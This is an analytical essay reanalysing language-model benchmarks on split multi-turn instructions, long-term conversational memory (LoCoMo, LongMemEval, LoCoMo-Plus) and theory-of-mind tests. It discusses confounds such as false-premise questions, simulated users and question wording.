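Scores are 33.3 points lower when instructions are split than when they are given in full. Mem0 recovers 2.9 of those points (9 per cent), and rewriting recovers 20.3 (61 per cent). These are separate interventions that might fix some of the same conversations, so the percentages can't be added together or treated as the shares of errors caused by memory and misjudged intent.

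The small gain from Mem0 is evidence against simple forgetting. The conversations are short, and a retrieval system has little to add when the facts are only a few messages back. But in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the loss by training models to keep a compact running memory as details arrived. The trained models also did better when they had the full history at test time, which suggests that they had learned to combine the pieces, not only store them.

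Two numbers in the study by Liu and colleagues need correcting. The results table gives GPT-5.2 an average of 92.7 per cent with full instructions, but its four task scores (83.2, 96.3, 90.2 and 94.5) average 91.05. Correcting this only raises the share of the gap that rewriting recovers from about 55 to 57 per cent. The second error is more misleading. Liu and colleagues write that models of all sizes lose a constant 60 per cent or so when an instruction is split, but in the table they reanalysed, about 60 per cent is the share that models keep. Stronger models do lose roughly as much as weaker ones, but a shared tendency to answer too early would explain this equally well as shared assumptions about the average user.

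### Is anything missing by the last turn?

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that necessary information is absent from the conversation, so neither a larger model nor better training alone can close the gap. That is true of the early turns, but by the last turn of a full-length conversation the simulated user has revealed every piece, apart from occasional errors in the simulation. The Mediator's success supports this. It works from the same transcript and its rules contain no facts about the problem, so it could not have supplied the target of 60 snowballs if the transcript had lacked it.

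Training can also close much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first trained a model to wait or ask for details when a request was incomplete. They then trained its final answer in a conversation to resemble the answer it would give if it received all the details in one message.

On maths problems, this closed 75 to 100 per cent of the gap in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent, about the same as the 71.5 per cent it scored when it got all the pieces in one message. Learning to wait accounted for about 40 per cent of that improvement, which supports the view that early guesses cause many of the errors. The smallest model got worse at one-message problems, and the main test used only about 100 instructions. Even so, the training included no information about individual users' habits, so a lack of that information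 can't have been what held the models back.

### The model's own earlier answers

Rewriting a conversation as a single request makes the user's intent explicit, but it also removes the model's earlier responses. In one rule, Liu and colleagues instruct the Mediator to take details only from the user, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". The gain could therefore come from the clearer request, the removal of old mistakes, or both.

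Laban and Hayashi had already run an experiment that helps separate these effects. In one version, the user restated all the pieces at the end of the conversation. In another, each message repeated the earlier pieces and added a new one.

| Average of four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Split, with all pieces restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
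| Split, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Split | 50.4% | 59.1% |

GPT-4o-mini scores 34 points lower when a request is split across several messages than when all the pieces are in one message. Restating everything in a final message recovers 16 of those points, though some of that gain may come from the extra attempt it allows. The other 18 points are still lost, even though the final message contains the whole request. The model scores 84.4 per cent when given a list of the same pieces on its own, so the earlier conversation is the likely cause of the remaining loss.

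This is a problem for the formula, which assumes that the rest of the conversation makes no difference once a model has the right intent. One could answer that the model's earlier replies mislead it about the intent, but that misjudgement would come from what the model wrote rather than from what the user left unsaid.

A more direct test is to change the model's replies and leave the user's messages alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged." This raised the average score by only 2.7 points, while splitting the instruction lowered it by about 19. The effect varied by task, from a gain of 22 points on tool tasks to a loss of 13 on code, where earlier replies often contain useful work. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, a short neutral reply raised scores by 6.9 points and one repeated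 to the length of the original raised them by 6.8, so the benefit there did not come from shortening the text.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a larger effect for database tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1 per cent with the whole conversation, 69.2 with its own earlier replies removed, and 75.7 when those replies were removed and another model wrote the request from the user's messages alone. Faithful summaries didn't help, probably because they preserve early mistakes. With them, the model scored 53.3 per cent at best. Summaries also did poorly in the study by Liu and colleagues.

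Mistakes in earlier replies can also mislead a model that is only supposed to review the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* found that, on hard problems, accuracy fell from 80 to 40 per cent in maths and from 53 to 11 per cent in code when the reviewing model could see those replies while extracting the user's request. These were single runs on about 20 problems each, but the drops are large.

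Deleting every model reply does not work for all tasks. In a simulated telephone-support task, where only the model's messages recorded the results of its checks, deleting them reduced the score to zero. Deletion does less harm in ordinary chat. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that 36.4 per cent of users' messages in real multi-turn conversations made sense on their own, and that a model often answered as well from the latest exchange alone as from the full history.

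### When the answer key expects repetition

The tool tasks also contain a pragmatic confound. Suppose a user asks for the areas of three gardens and gives the measurements over several messages. A model that has already calculated two areas may send only the third, as a person might, to avoid repeating finished work. The benchmark grades only the last message and requires all three calculations. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes the model's assumption as reasonable and adds an instruction to repeat every call.

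This may explain why rewriting the request and replacing the model's earlier calls with "Acknowledged" both helped most on the tool tasks. In either case, the model sees no finished work that it could leave out. Rewriting raised GPT-4o-mini's score on these tasks from 45.5 to 85.7 per cent. On the other three tasks, it raised the average from 56.3 to 70.0 per cent, compared with 84.6 with full instructions. Rewriting therefore recovers about 48 per cent of the gap on those three tasks, compared with 61 per cent when the tool tasks are included.

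### A user who never objects

The simulated user supplies facts but never tells the model that an answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues call this user passive and attribute much of the drift to that passivity. Suppose the model replies to the first snowball message by assuming that Jay has already made ten, and the user's next message gives only Jay's hourly rate. In a conversation between people, not correcting the assumption would be some evidence of accepting it. None of the user's later messages contradicts it, so the model has some reason to keep it.

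The excuse doesn't cover every error. Even if the model first assumed a target of 30, the user would later say outright that it is 60. A model that kept using 30 after that would be ignoring the user's statement.

The passive user also makes the rewriting results hard to generalise. One of the learned rules is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved the last answer isn't satisfied with it. This rule is almost bound to work in this benchmark, because the conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct. A real user might be happy with an answer and move on to the next detail without saying so. Other rules describe how a typical maths problem is laid out, with the starting conditions first and the question last. Liu and colleagues didn't test on the examples they used to learn the rules, but the test items have the same format and the same kind of simulated user.

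Real users complain more. *PersonaForge* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, found that users explicitly pointed out errors in 38.7 per cent of sessions with more than one turn. In a preliminary test, Chen, Wu and Leskovec used a simulated user who gave false values and later corrected them. Their trained version of Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as it had on the same problems with a user who made no mistakes. So the benefit of their training, at least, doesn't seem to depend on the user never correcting anything.

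### When the user considers a change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested more directly whether models misjudge intent, using eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In one of their 414 tasks, a chef buys four bags of onions and the model has to work out the cost. Partway through, the user either asks two questions about the number of bags, or suggests changing it to two and then accepts or rejects the change. They also tested putting the suggestion, the decision and the rest of the task in a single message.

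| Average of eight models | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Two questions that change nothing | – | 51.0% |
| Change suggested and accepted | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Change suggested and rejected | 84.2% | 47.4% |

A rejected suggestion should not change the answer, but it lowers scores by 7.5 points when the exchange fits in one message and by 8.1 points when it takes several. Models do sometimes misjudge which requirements still apply, but about as often in one message as over several. Both drops are small compared with the 36 points lost by splitting the task.

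Some of these errors aren't failures to remember a number. In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 for each piece of work, and the user suggests changing this to $0.90 but then rejects the change. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway, so it had retained the figure, though it may have lost track of the rejection. Across Luna and two other models, 60 per cent of the 748 new errors that followed a rejected change contained the rejected content. This count includes content in explanations and comments, so some answers may have mentioned the rejected suggestion without relying on it.

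The overall loss varies widely between tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96 to 93 per cent on code but from 94 to 43 on databases. Five of the eight models, including Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, solved at least 99 of the 107 database tasks when each was given in one message, but only 45 or 46 when the tasks were split. Such different models would be unlikely to get almost the same score by chance. If they failed the same tasks, the cause may be something they shared, such as the simulated user's wording or the way the benchmark marks the final query. Chen and colleagues inspected a sample of the user's messages and judged that 98.6 per cent conveyed the necessary information, which makes missing facts a less likely cause than the marking. Giving each model the user's actual messages joined into one would help to identify the cause. If the score stayed near 43 per cent, neither forgetting nor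 the model's earlier replies could explain the loss.

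## Do long-term memory benchmarks measure recall or the reading of hints?

An assistant that someone uses for months has to remember what they said in earlier sessions, and several benchmarks test this. Some of their questions assume something false, and others depend on a hint the user gave weeks earlier. A system can answer either type of question incorrectly without having forgotten anything.

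### LoCoMo's false-premise questions

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, now the standard benchmark of this type. Its conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, spread over up to 32 sessions. According to the paper's project page, pairs of language-model agents wrote the conversations, each agent with its own personality and timeline of life events, and people then edited them.

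The public version has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. Of these, 841 ask about a single stated fact, 282 require combining several facts, 321 are about dates or the order of events, and 96 also need general knowledge. The other 446 are labelled "adversarial", and *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trick questions with false premises.

In one conversation, Melanie tells Caroline that she ran a charity race last Saturday. A false-premise question might ask when *Caroline* ran her charity race. The mark then depends both on what the system remembers and on how it treats the presupposition:

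| What the system remembers | Reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Melanie ran the race | "That was Melanie, not Caroline" | Right |
| Melanie ran the race, but it goes along with the question | "Last Saturday" | Wrong |
| Somebody ran a race | "Last Saturday" | Wrong |
| Nothing about a race | "No information available" | Right |

The second and third rows show the same wrong answer, although only the third is a memory failure. In the last row, a system gets credit for forgetting, which is why *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves the adversarial questions out of its main results. A system that answered "no information available" to everything would get full marks on those questions and 22 per cent on the whole benchmark.

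Published scores show signs of this effect. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, gave GPT-4o either the whole conversation or only the five passages that a search tool ranked highest. With the best of three search tools, GPT-4o's accuracy on single facts fell from 78 to 50 per cent, but its accuracy on false-premise questions rose from 49 to 60 per cent. *CUE-Mem* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a benchmark with misleading answer options. Memory systems using GPT-5.4-mini correctly refused to answer 38 per cent of the time when the evidence was explicit and 80 per cent when it was implicit, apparently because they had missed the implicit evidence altogether.

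Researchers also disagree about what the correct answers are. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that 444 of the 446 questions have an empty reference answer. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) instead finds ordinary statements, such as "self-care is important", and concludes that the questions are answerable. Those statements are probably the tempting wrong answers, which the data file stores separately. If so, scoring against them credits a system for accepting the false premise. Even without a reference answer, a judge can score a reply by checking whether it refuses to answer or corrects the premise, as Li and colleagues' judge does.

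### What changes when papers leave these questions out

Many papers leave out the adversarial questions and report only the other 1,540. Dai and colleagues say that the adversarial questions lack reliable answers for automatic scoring, and *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) argues that they mainly test whether a system can detect an unanswerable question. Papers often adopt the exclusion from earlier work. *MemForest* (2026) notes that the public test code for two memory systems, Mem0 and EverMemOS, filters out the adversarial questions.

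Leaving them out can reverse a ranking. The averages below combine the category scores that Li and colleagues published with the number of questions of each type, so they differ slightly from some of the paper's own averages:

| Model, reading the whole conversation | All 1,986 questions | Without false premises | False premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5% | 62.2% | 68.1% |
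| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 70.5% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.1% | 65.9% | 17.5% |

Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1 and 8 points higher than GPT-5 nano across all the questions. On the questions without false premises, it trails GPT-4.1 by 8 points and GPT-5 nano by 4. GPT-5 nano answers three-quarters of the single-fact questions correctly, so poor recall alone is unlikely to explain its score of 17.5 per cent on the false-premise questions. It probably accepts many premises that it could have checked.

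The same arithmetic shows which results could change for RecMem, a memory system that summarises a topic only after the user has returned to it several times. With GPT-4.1-mini, RecMem answered 1,249 of the 1,540 questions correctly, 189 more than the best rival memory system, A-Mem. A-Mem would have to score 42 percentage points higher than RecMem on the missing 446 questions to catch up, so RecMem's lead is fairly safe. When given the full transcript, the model answered only 57 more questions correctly than RecMem. (The paper prints the transcript's overall score as 84.18 per cent, but its category scores give 84.8.) That lead would disappear if RecMem scored 13 points higher on the false-premise questions than the model with the full transcript. This is plausible, since GPT-4o with a search tool scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o with the whole conversation.

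Keeping the adversarial questions can also change what a method must do to score highest. In *Route to Remember* (2026), two ways of storing memories scored 46.9 and 46.4 per cent overall, and both failed on the adversarial questions. A method that checked its answers and rewrote them where necessary scored 73.1 per cent on those questions and had the best overall score, 60.4 per cent. The paper attributes this overall lead to better refusals.

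### Indirect evidence in LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives false premises much less weight. It has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant, 30 of them altered to contain a false premise. The correct response to those 30 is to say that the information is unknown. A system that accepted every false premise would lose 6 points, compared with 22 on LoCoMo. Dai and colleagues include all 500 questions but sort them into six types, none of them for false premises, so their results don't show how any system handled the altered questions.

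Many of the ordinary questions depend on indirect statements. Wu and colleagues told the simulated user not to announce facts outright. A user who bought a new car last month, for example, might mention it in passing while asking for help with car insurance, and the assistant has to notice it. In a small trial with 97 questions, the chatbot platform Coze often failed to record facts that users gave indirectly, whereas ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on.

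The researchers also tested models on only the sessions that contained the evidence. GPT-4o scored 87.0 per cent on these sessions and 60.6 per cent on a full history of about 115,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The evidence was equally indirect in both conditions, so a failure to understand indirect statements can explain at most the 13 per cent of questions that GPT-4o missed with the evidence sessions alone. It can't explain the further drop by itself, although indirect statements may be harder to find in a long history than plain ones. LongMemEval has no plainly worded version to test that.

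### How LoCoMo-Plus tests hints

Li and colleagues released LoCoMo-Plus in February 2026 to test whether a system applies what a user implied earlier. In their introductory example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to minimise distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start watching a popular new TV series. A good reply takes the exam into account, though the question doesn't mention it.

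The benchmark calls the earlier remark the cue and the later one the trigger. The researchers built the pairs as follows:

1. Language models wrote two-line exchanges in which a speaker reveals a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value.
2. People kept the cues that were worth remembering, meaning that they would affect later behaviour and that a reader couldn't guess them from context.
3. Language models wrote triggers set between a week and several months later. The prompt asked for remarks that people could connect with the cue but a similarity search could not, and told the model not to reuse the cue's nouns or verbs.
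4. Two programs flagged pairs that were still too similar, one by comparing words and the other by comparing meanings, and the researchers removed them.
5. People checked that a helpful reply to the trigger required the cue.
6. The researchers inserted each pair into a LoCoMo conversation, with other dialogue in between.

This produced 401 items. Every system did far worse on them than on LoCoMo:

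| | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o with the best search tool | 45.3% | 15.6% |

The kind of hint seems to matter little. *PreCoMem* (2026) reports that another memory system using GPT-4o scored 22.4 per cent overall, and between 21.6 and 23.0 per cent on each of the four kinds.

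### Why the gap doesn't isolate pragmatic inference

The two benchmarks also differ in how easy the relevant passage is to find and in what counts as a correct answer, so having to infer what the user meant may not explain all of Gemini's 46-point gap.

The filtering deliberately makes retrieval harder, because memory systems usually search for passages that resemble the query. *Madeleine* (2026) found that, before special training, a search tool placed the right memory among its top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time when the link to the query was direct, but only 5.6 per cent when it was indirect. Training raised the indirect figure to 27.7 per cent. A system that never finds the remark about the exam cannot interpret it. Models that read the whole conversation don't use a search tool, but shared words help them too.

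The judge adds a different problem. It marks a reply correct if it acknowledges the cue or adapts to it, and wrong if it ignores the cue and stays generic. That works well for the TV series, but many triggers aren't questions. In one item, a speaker gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis. Months later, the speaker remarks that they barely recognise the person who used to grab whatever sounded good. Someone who remembered the cousin might still reply, "It's great how much you've changed," rather than bring up a relative's illness, and the judge would probably mark that reply wrong.

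The scoring rule could also credit a system that remembers nothing. In another speaker's cue, they turn down clients with unrealistic deadlines to protect the team's wellbeing. The trigger mentions having "protected my team from burnout for years", so a reply that only repeats the trigger might seem to show memory of the cue. Long gaps raise a further doubt, because a user who was preparing for an exam months ago may well have taken it by now. The judge's labels agreed fairly well with those of two people (0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.90 between the people themselves), but this shows only that all three applied the rule similarly. Li and colleagues don't report how often people's own replies would pass.

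The effect of conversation length also suggests that memory plays a part. Li and colleagues tested 100 items of each kind while increasing the number of turns. Questions about simple facts stayed easy, questions about events became steadily harder, and scores on the hint items collapsed quickly. If models couldn't interpret the hints, they would do badly even in short conversations. The result is more consistent with a failure to find or use a distant hint, but without an explicit version of the items, it's again unclear how much the implied wording contributes.

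### JustMem and the case for retrieval

If memory access causes most of the failures, better retrieval should raise scores even with the same answering model. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a rise. Its system divides a conversation into short notes, averaging 18 tokens, each recording one fact, event or preference. A planning step identifies what evidence a query needs and can rephrase the query in up to two other ways to widen the search. The answering model normally receives the ten best notes, plus parts of the original conversation if the planning step flags that exact details matter.

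GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers in every row below, and the LoCoMo scores leave out false premises:

| | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 57.2% | 21.7% |
| Simple search | 63.8% | 15.7% |
| A-Mem | 67.9% | 18.2% |
| MemOS | 65.1% | 31.7% |
| JustMem | 79.6% | 62.6% |

Given the whole conversation, which contained every cue, the model scored only 21.7 per cent. With JustMem, the same model scored 41 points more. So on at least two-fifths of the items, the model could give an acceptable reply but failed to when it had to find the cue in the full text. This is strong evidence that most of the original failures did not come from an inability to understand hints.

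*T-Mem* (2026) supports this conclusion with a different method. When T-Mem stores a remark, it also stores associations that could help retrieve the remark later. It scored 80.3 per cent on LoCoMo and only 5.5 points less on LoCoMo-Plus. It used its own prompts for answering and judging, so we can't compare that score directly with JustMem's.

Neither result rules out pragmatic inference, because both systems may do some of it during storage or search. T-Mem can't write a useful association for the exam remark without inferring what it might imply about later plans. JustMem's planner may do something similar when it rephrases a question about a TV series. JustMem's notes also restate the user's remarks as short, self-contained facts, which makes them easier to use as well as to find. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately on LoCoMo and LongMemEval but not on LoCoMo-Plus,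 so we don't know which part produced the gain. We also don't know whether the remaining 37 per cent of failures came from missing notes or from notes the model didn't apply. The comparison also leaves out LightMem and SimpleMem, JustMem's two closest rivals on LoCoMo.

JustMem's usual prompt may have helped too. It tells the model to inspect all the relevant memories before using them to answer, which suits a judge that checks for a mention of the cue. But the instruction helps little if the right memory is missing. Simple search and A-Mem also gave the model retrieved memories, and both did worse than giving it the whole conversation.

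### Telling the model what kind of question it faces

LoCoMo's usual procedure gives the model the type of each question before asking it. Li and colleagues compared this with asking the questions as a natural continuation of the dialogue. Revealing the type raised scores disproportionately on questions about time and questions with false premises.

A drop in accommodation would easily explain the gain on false premises. A note that the question may be unanswerable removes the usual reason to accept its presupposition, but adds nothing to the model's memory. So without the note, the model probably made some of its errors by going along with the question.

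The note could also just make a model refuse to answer more often, so a fair test would add it to questions with true premises too, such as one asking when Melanie ran her race. Until researchers agree on one procedure, false-premise scores from studies that reveal the question type can't be compared with scores from studies that don't.

### The control that would settle it

CUE-Mem comes closest to the comparison that LoCoMo-Plus lacks, because it contains both explicit and implicit evidence. People who read the full histories scored 83.2 per cent on the explicit items and 82.8 on the implicit ones. Memory systems did much worse on the implicit items, and even the best scored far below a model given the relevant evidence directly. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is preserving and finding scattered evidence. However, its implicit evidence includes background details and recurring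 patterns in conversations with pictures, which a speaker may not have intended as hints.

The most useful addition to LoCoMo-Plus would be an explicit version of every cue, placed either in its original position or just before the trigger, as in the two-by-two design described earlier. The exam remark could become, "Until my exam in June, talk me out of anything fun." This states what the user wants from the assistant but avoids the words "watch", "TV" and "series", so it shouldn't be much easier to find by matching words. The session dates should show that the exam is still ahead. Another version, in which the exam is over, would reveal which systems bring up old memories whether or not they are relevant.

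The first scores to check are those with the cue next to the trigger, where neither version requires a long search. If a model gives good advice after the explicit cue but not after the original one, it has failed to draw the inference. If it does equally well after both and fails only when the cues are far from the trigger, the problem is memory access. JustMem's results make the second outcome likely for many of the 401 items, at least with GPT-4.1-mini.

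## Do theory-of-mind tests measure reasoning about beliefs or the reading of speakers?

A theory-of-mind test usually consists of a short story and a question about what one of the characters knows, believes or intends. To answer correctly, a model has to work out both the character's state of mind and what the question means. Psychologists met this problem in tests of young children long before anyone gave such tests to language models.

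### The false-belief task and one added word

The best-known theory-of-mind test checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something false. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) describes the classic version, from 1983. Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, where will he look for it? The correct answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see his mother move the chocolate. Four- and five-year-olds often get this right, but three-year-olds typically say the drawer.

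The drawer is also a sensible answer to a slightly different question, namely where Maxi has to look if he wants his chocolate. As Bloom and German (2000) point out, a child has to understand that the experimenter is asking where the character will look, not where the character should look. In 1991 Siegal and Beattie tested whether this misreading explained the failures. They asked some children where the character would look and others where the character would look *first*. Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006), in *Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*, report the results alongside their own repetition of the test with 194 children in Iran:

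| Children who got both stories right | "Look" | "Look first" |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds, Siegal and Beattie | 20% | 60% |
| Four-year-olds, Siegal and Beattie | 30% | 65% |
| Three-year-olds, Iran | 9% | 37% |
| Four-year-olds, Iran | 43% | 75% |

Westra, in *Talking about Minds*, explains why a young child might miss the point of the original question. Adults seldom mention beliefs when they explain what people do. If someone asks why Sally opened the cookie jar, the natural answer is that she wanted a cookie. Adding that she believed the jar held cookies would give the listener more information than they need, which goes against Grice's maxim of Quantity. A three-year-old therefore has little reason to expect a question about a belief.

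Adding "first" could have helped children just by hinting that the search would fail, since they could then name the empty place without considering what the character believes. Siegal and Beattie checked this with stories in which the character's belief was true. A child who followed the hint would get those wrong, but 83 per cent of the children who heard "first" were right, the same share as on the false-belief stories. The groups had only 12 children each, though Yazdi and colleagues found the same pattern in Iran with similarly small groups.

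The main reply is Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis of 178 studies. Wording such as "look first" helped only the older children, and no change to the task brought the youngest above chance. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief really changes between about two and a half and five. Children also did no better when asked "Where does Maxi *think* his chocolate is?", which is a serious problem for the misreading explanation because that question can hardly mean where he ought to look.

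Yazdi and colleagues answered that "first" helped at every age they tested. Among their youngest children, aged 36 to 41 months, correct answers rose from 7 to 40 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two places. The wording of the question seems to account for much of these children's consistent preference for the wrong place, but the result doesn't show that they understood false beliefs. Yazdi and colleagues suggest that "first" not only prevents a misreading but also draws attention to the place the character has in mind, so the child needs less self-control to set aside the real one.

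### Unable to infer or unwilling to say

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B a set of established tests. All three models handled the ordinary false-belief stories almost perfectly. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except one about faux pas, or unintended insults, where it did worse. Llama 2, generally the weakest of the three models, did better than people on that test.

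In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. Test-takers must then say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but usually replied that the story didn't make it clear whether Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew.

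The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might think of several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might know which was most likely but avoid committing to an answer. When they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right, so it could evidently make the inference and rank the possibilities.

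But "didn't know" was the correct answer to every item, so a model that always assumed ignorance would also get full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested ignorance, suggested knowledge or suggested neither. GPT-4's answers moved in the right direction in both cases. Llama 2 was no more likely to say "knew" when the remark implied knowledge than when it was neutral, so its high score on the original test probably came from a habit of assuming ignorance. The share of "can't tell" answers also differed:

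| Answered "can't tell" | Ignorance implied | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 47% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the neutral version, GPT-4's doubt is easier to defend than the other models' certainty.

Strachan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's reluctance to training that discourages unsupported claims. A literal reading of the question would have the same effect, because the story never states what Lisa knew. Asking which possibility is more likely makes it clear that a probable answer is enough, which would help an overcautious model and a literal one equally. The experiment rules out an inability to infer, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was being cautious or reading the question literally.

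### What a pass or a failure can show

Other researchers altered the stories so that the belief was no longer false. In a standard item, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. In the altered version, the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the bag held chocolate, and some researchers took this as evidence that it had no theory of mind. But Strachan and colleagues gave such stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations too.

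*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pi and colleagues spelled out what the altered details implied, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag. Many of the errors disappeared. In those cases the model had probably failed to infer what the details implied, rather than failed to reason about beliefs.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean two things by "having" it. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. For example, a program that looks up every product in a table can give correct answers without having learned to multiply. Most of the positive findings concern answers, while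 the altered stories are meant to reveal how a model reaches them, so both groups can be right. Hu and colleagues think tests should target the computation.

They also warn that turning a staged test into text adds a pragmatic confound. A child watching puppets chooses what to look at, but a reader sees only the details the writer chose to mention and expects them to matter. If a story about the transparent bag adds "She cannot smell what is in the bag", the reader learns nothing new about bags but may take it as a hint that Sam will have to rely on the label.

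In an item from an existing benchmark, the label on a hard drive "confusingly" says that it contains video files, when it contains audio. The new engineer's boss tells her what is on the drive and to ignore the label. The answer key assumes that she believes her boss, but "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that somebody will be confused. Hu and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may make them more likely to read meaning into such details. They argue from examples like this one and did not test them. A simple test would be to delete "confusingly" and compare the answers.

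### "Thinks" and "looks for" in 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, measured how a small change in wording affects the beliefs models attribute to characters. They tested 41 open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families on 12 stories, each in 16 versions. One character puts an object somewhere, and another moves it while the first is either present or away. The last sentence breaks off just before naming a place, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the old and new places.

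In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4 per cent accuracy and the best reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's size. The sample leaves out the strongest commercial models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform.

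The last sentence was either "John thinks the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the...". Both people and the models on average leaned more towards the book's old location with "thinks" than with "looks for". The effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the range for models.

Trott and colleagues suggest a reason that resembles a scalar implicature. "John knows the book is in the box" presupposes that the book is there. A speaker who says "thinks" instead of the stronger "knows" hints that John may be wrong. The researchers didn't test "knows", so we can't tell whether it would shift the attributed belief towards the book's real location.

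The wording "looks for" may also be part of the cause. A sentence about where John looks for the book could describe where he finally searches, which may be how the three-year-olds understood the question about Maxi. Changing it to "John first looks for the book in the..." would test this.

The effect matters for scoring because the old place is the correct answer only when John missed the move. Suppose a model ignores what John saw and chooses the old place 60 per cent of the time after "looks for" and 75 per cent after "thinks". On a test with only false-belief stories, changing "looks for" to "thinks" would raise its score by 15 points. If half the stories were true-belief stories, it would score 50 per cent with either verb.

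### Parsing, tracking and belief reasoning

Newer benchmarks use longer stories with more characters, so a model can go wrong before it reasons about anyone's beliefs. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, separate three steps: parsing the story into events, tracking how each event changes the situation, and reasoning about beliefs.

In their method, a language model translates the story into a formal list of events, using seven actions such as "move", "open" and "tell". An ordinary program then carries out the events in order, ignores any that are impossible and records the situation after each one. The language model answers the question from this record. The researchers also ran a version without the program to see how much the translation achieved by itself. They used three benchmarks. MMToM-QA is about one person's actions in a household,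 MuMa-ToM is about the actions and conversations of several people, and FanToM is about conversations in which some people lack information that others have.

| GPT-4o | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning from the story | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| With the list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| With the program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

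Another table in the paper gives 78.5 per cent for GPT-4o on FanToM with the record. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these benchmarks mainly because their parsing and tracking are unreliable, not because they reason poorly about beliefs. On all three, the list of events produced more of the gain than the record did.

The researchers inspected 40 of the remaining errors. In 27 of them, the record was correct but the model reasoned badly from it. In one, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, and the model concluded that she was looking for chips.

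However, the record lists which objects each character has seen and which statements each has heard, and working this out is part of what a theory-of-mind test is supposed to measure. Once it is established that Maxi didn't see the chocolate move, inferring what he believes takes little more reasoning. On FanToM, where questions ask who has access to some piece of information, an entry saying that a person heard it nearly gives the answer. The gains therefore overstate how much of the difficulty is unrelated to theory of mind.

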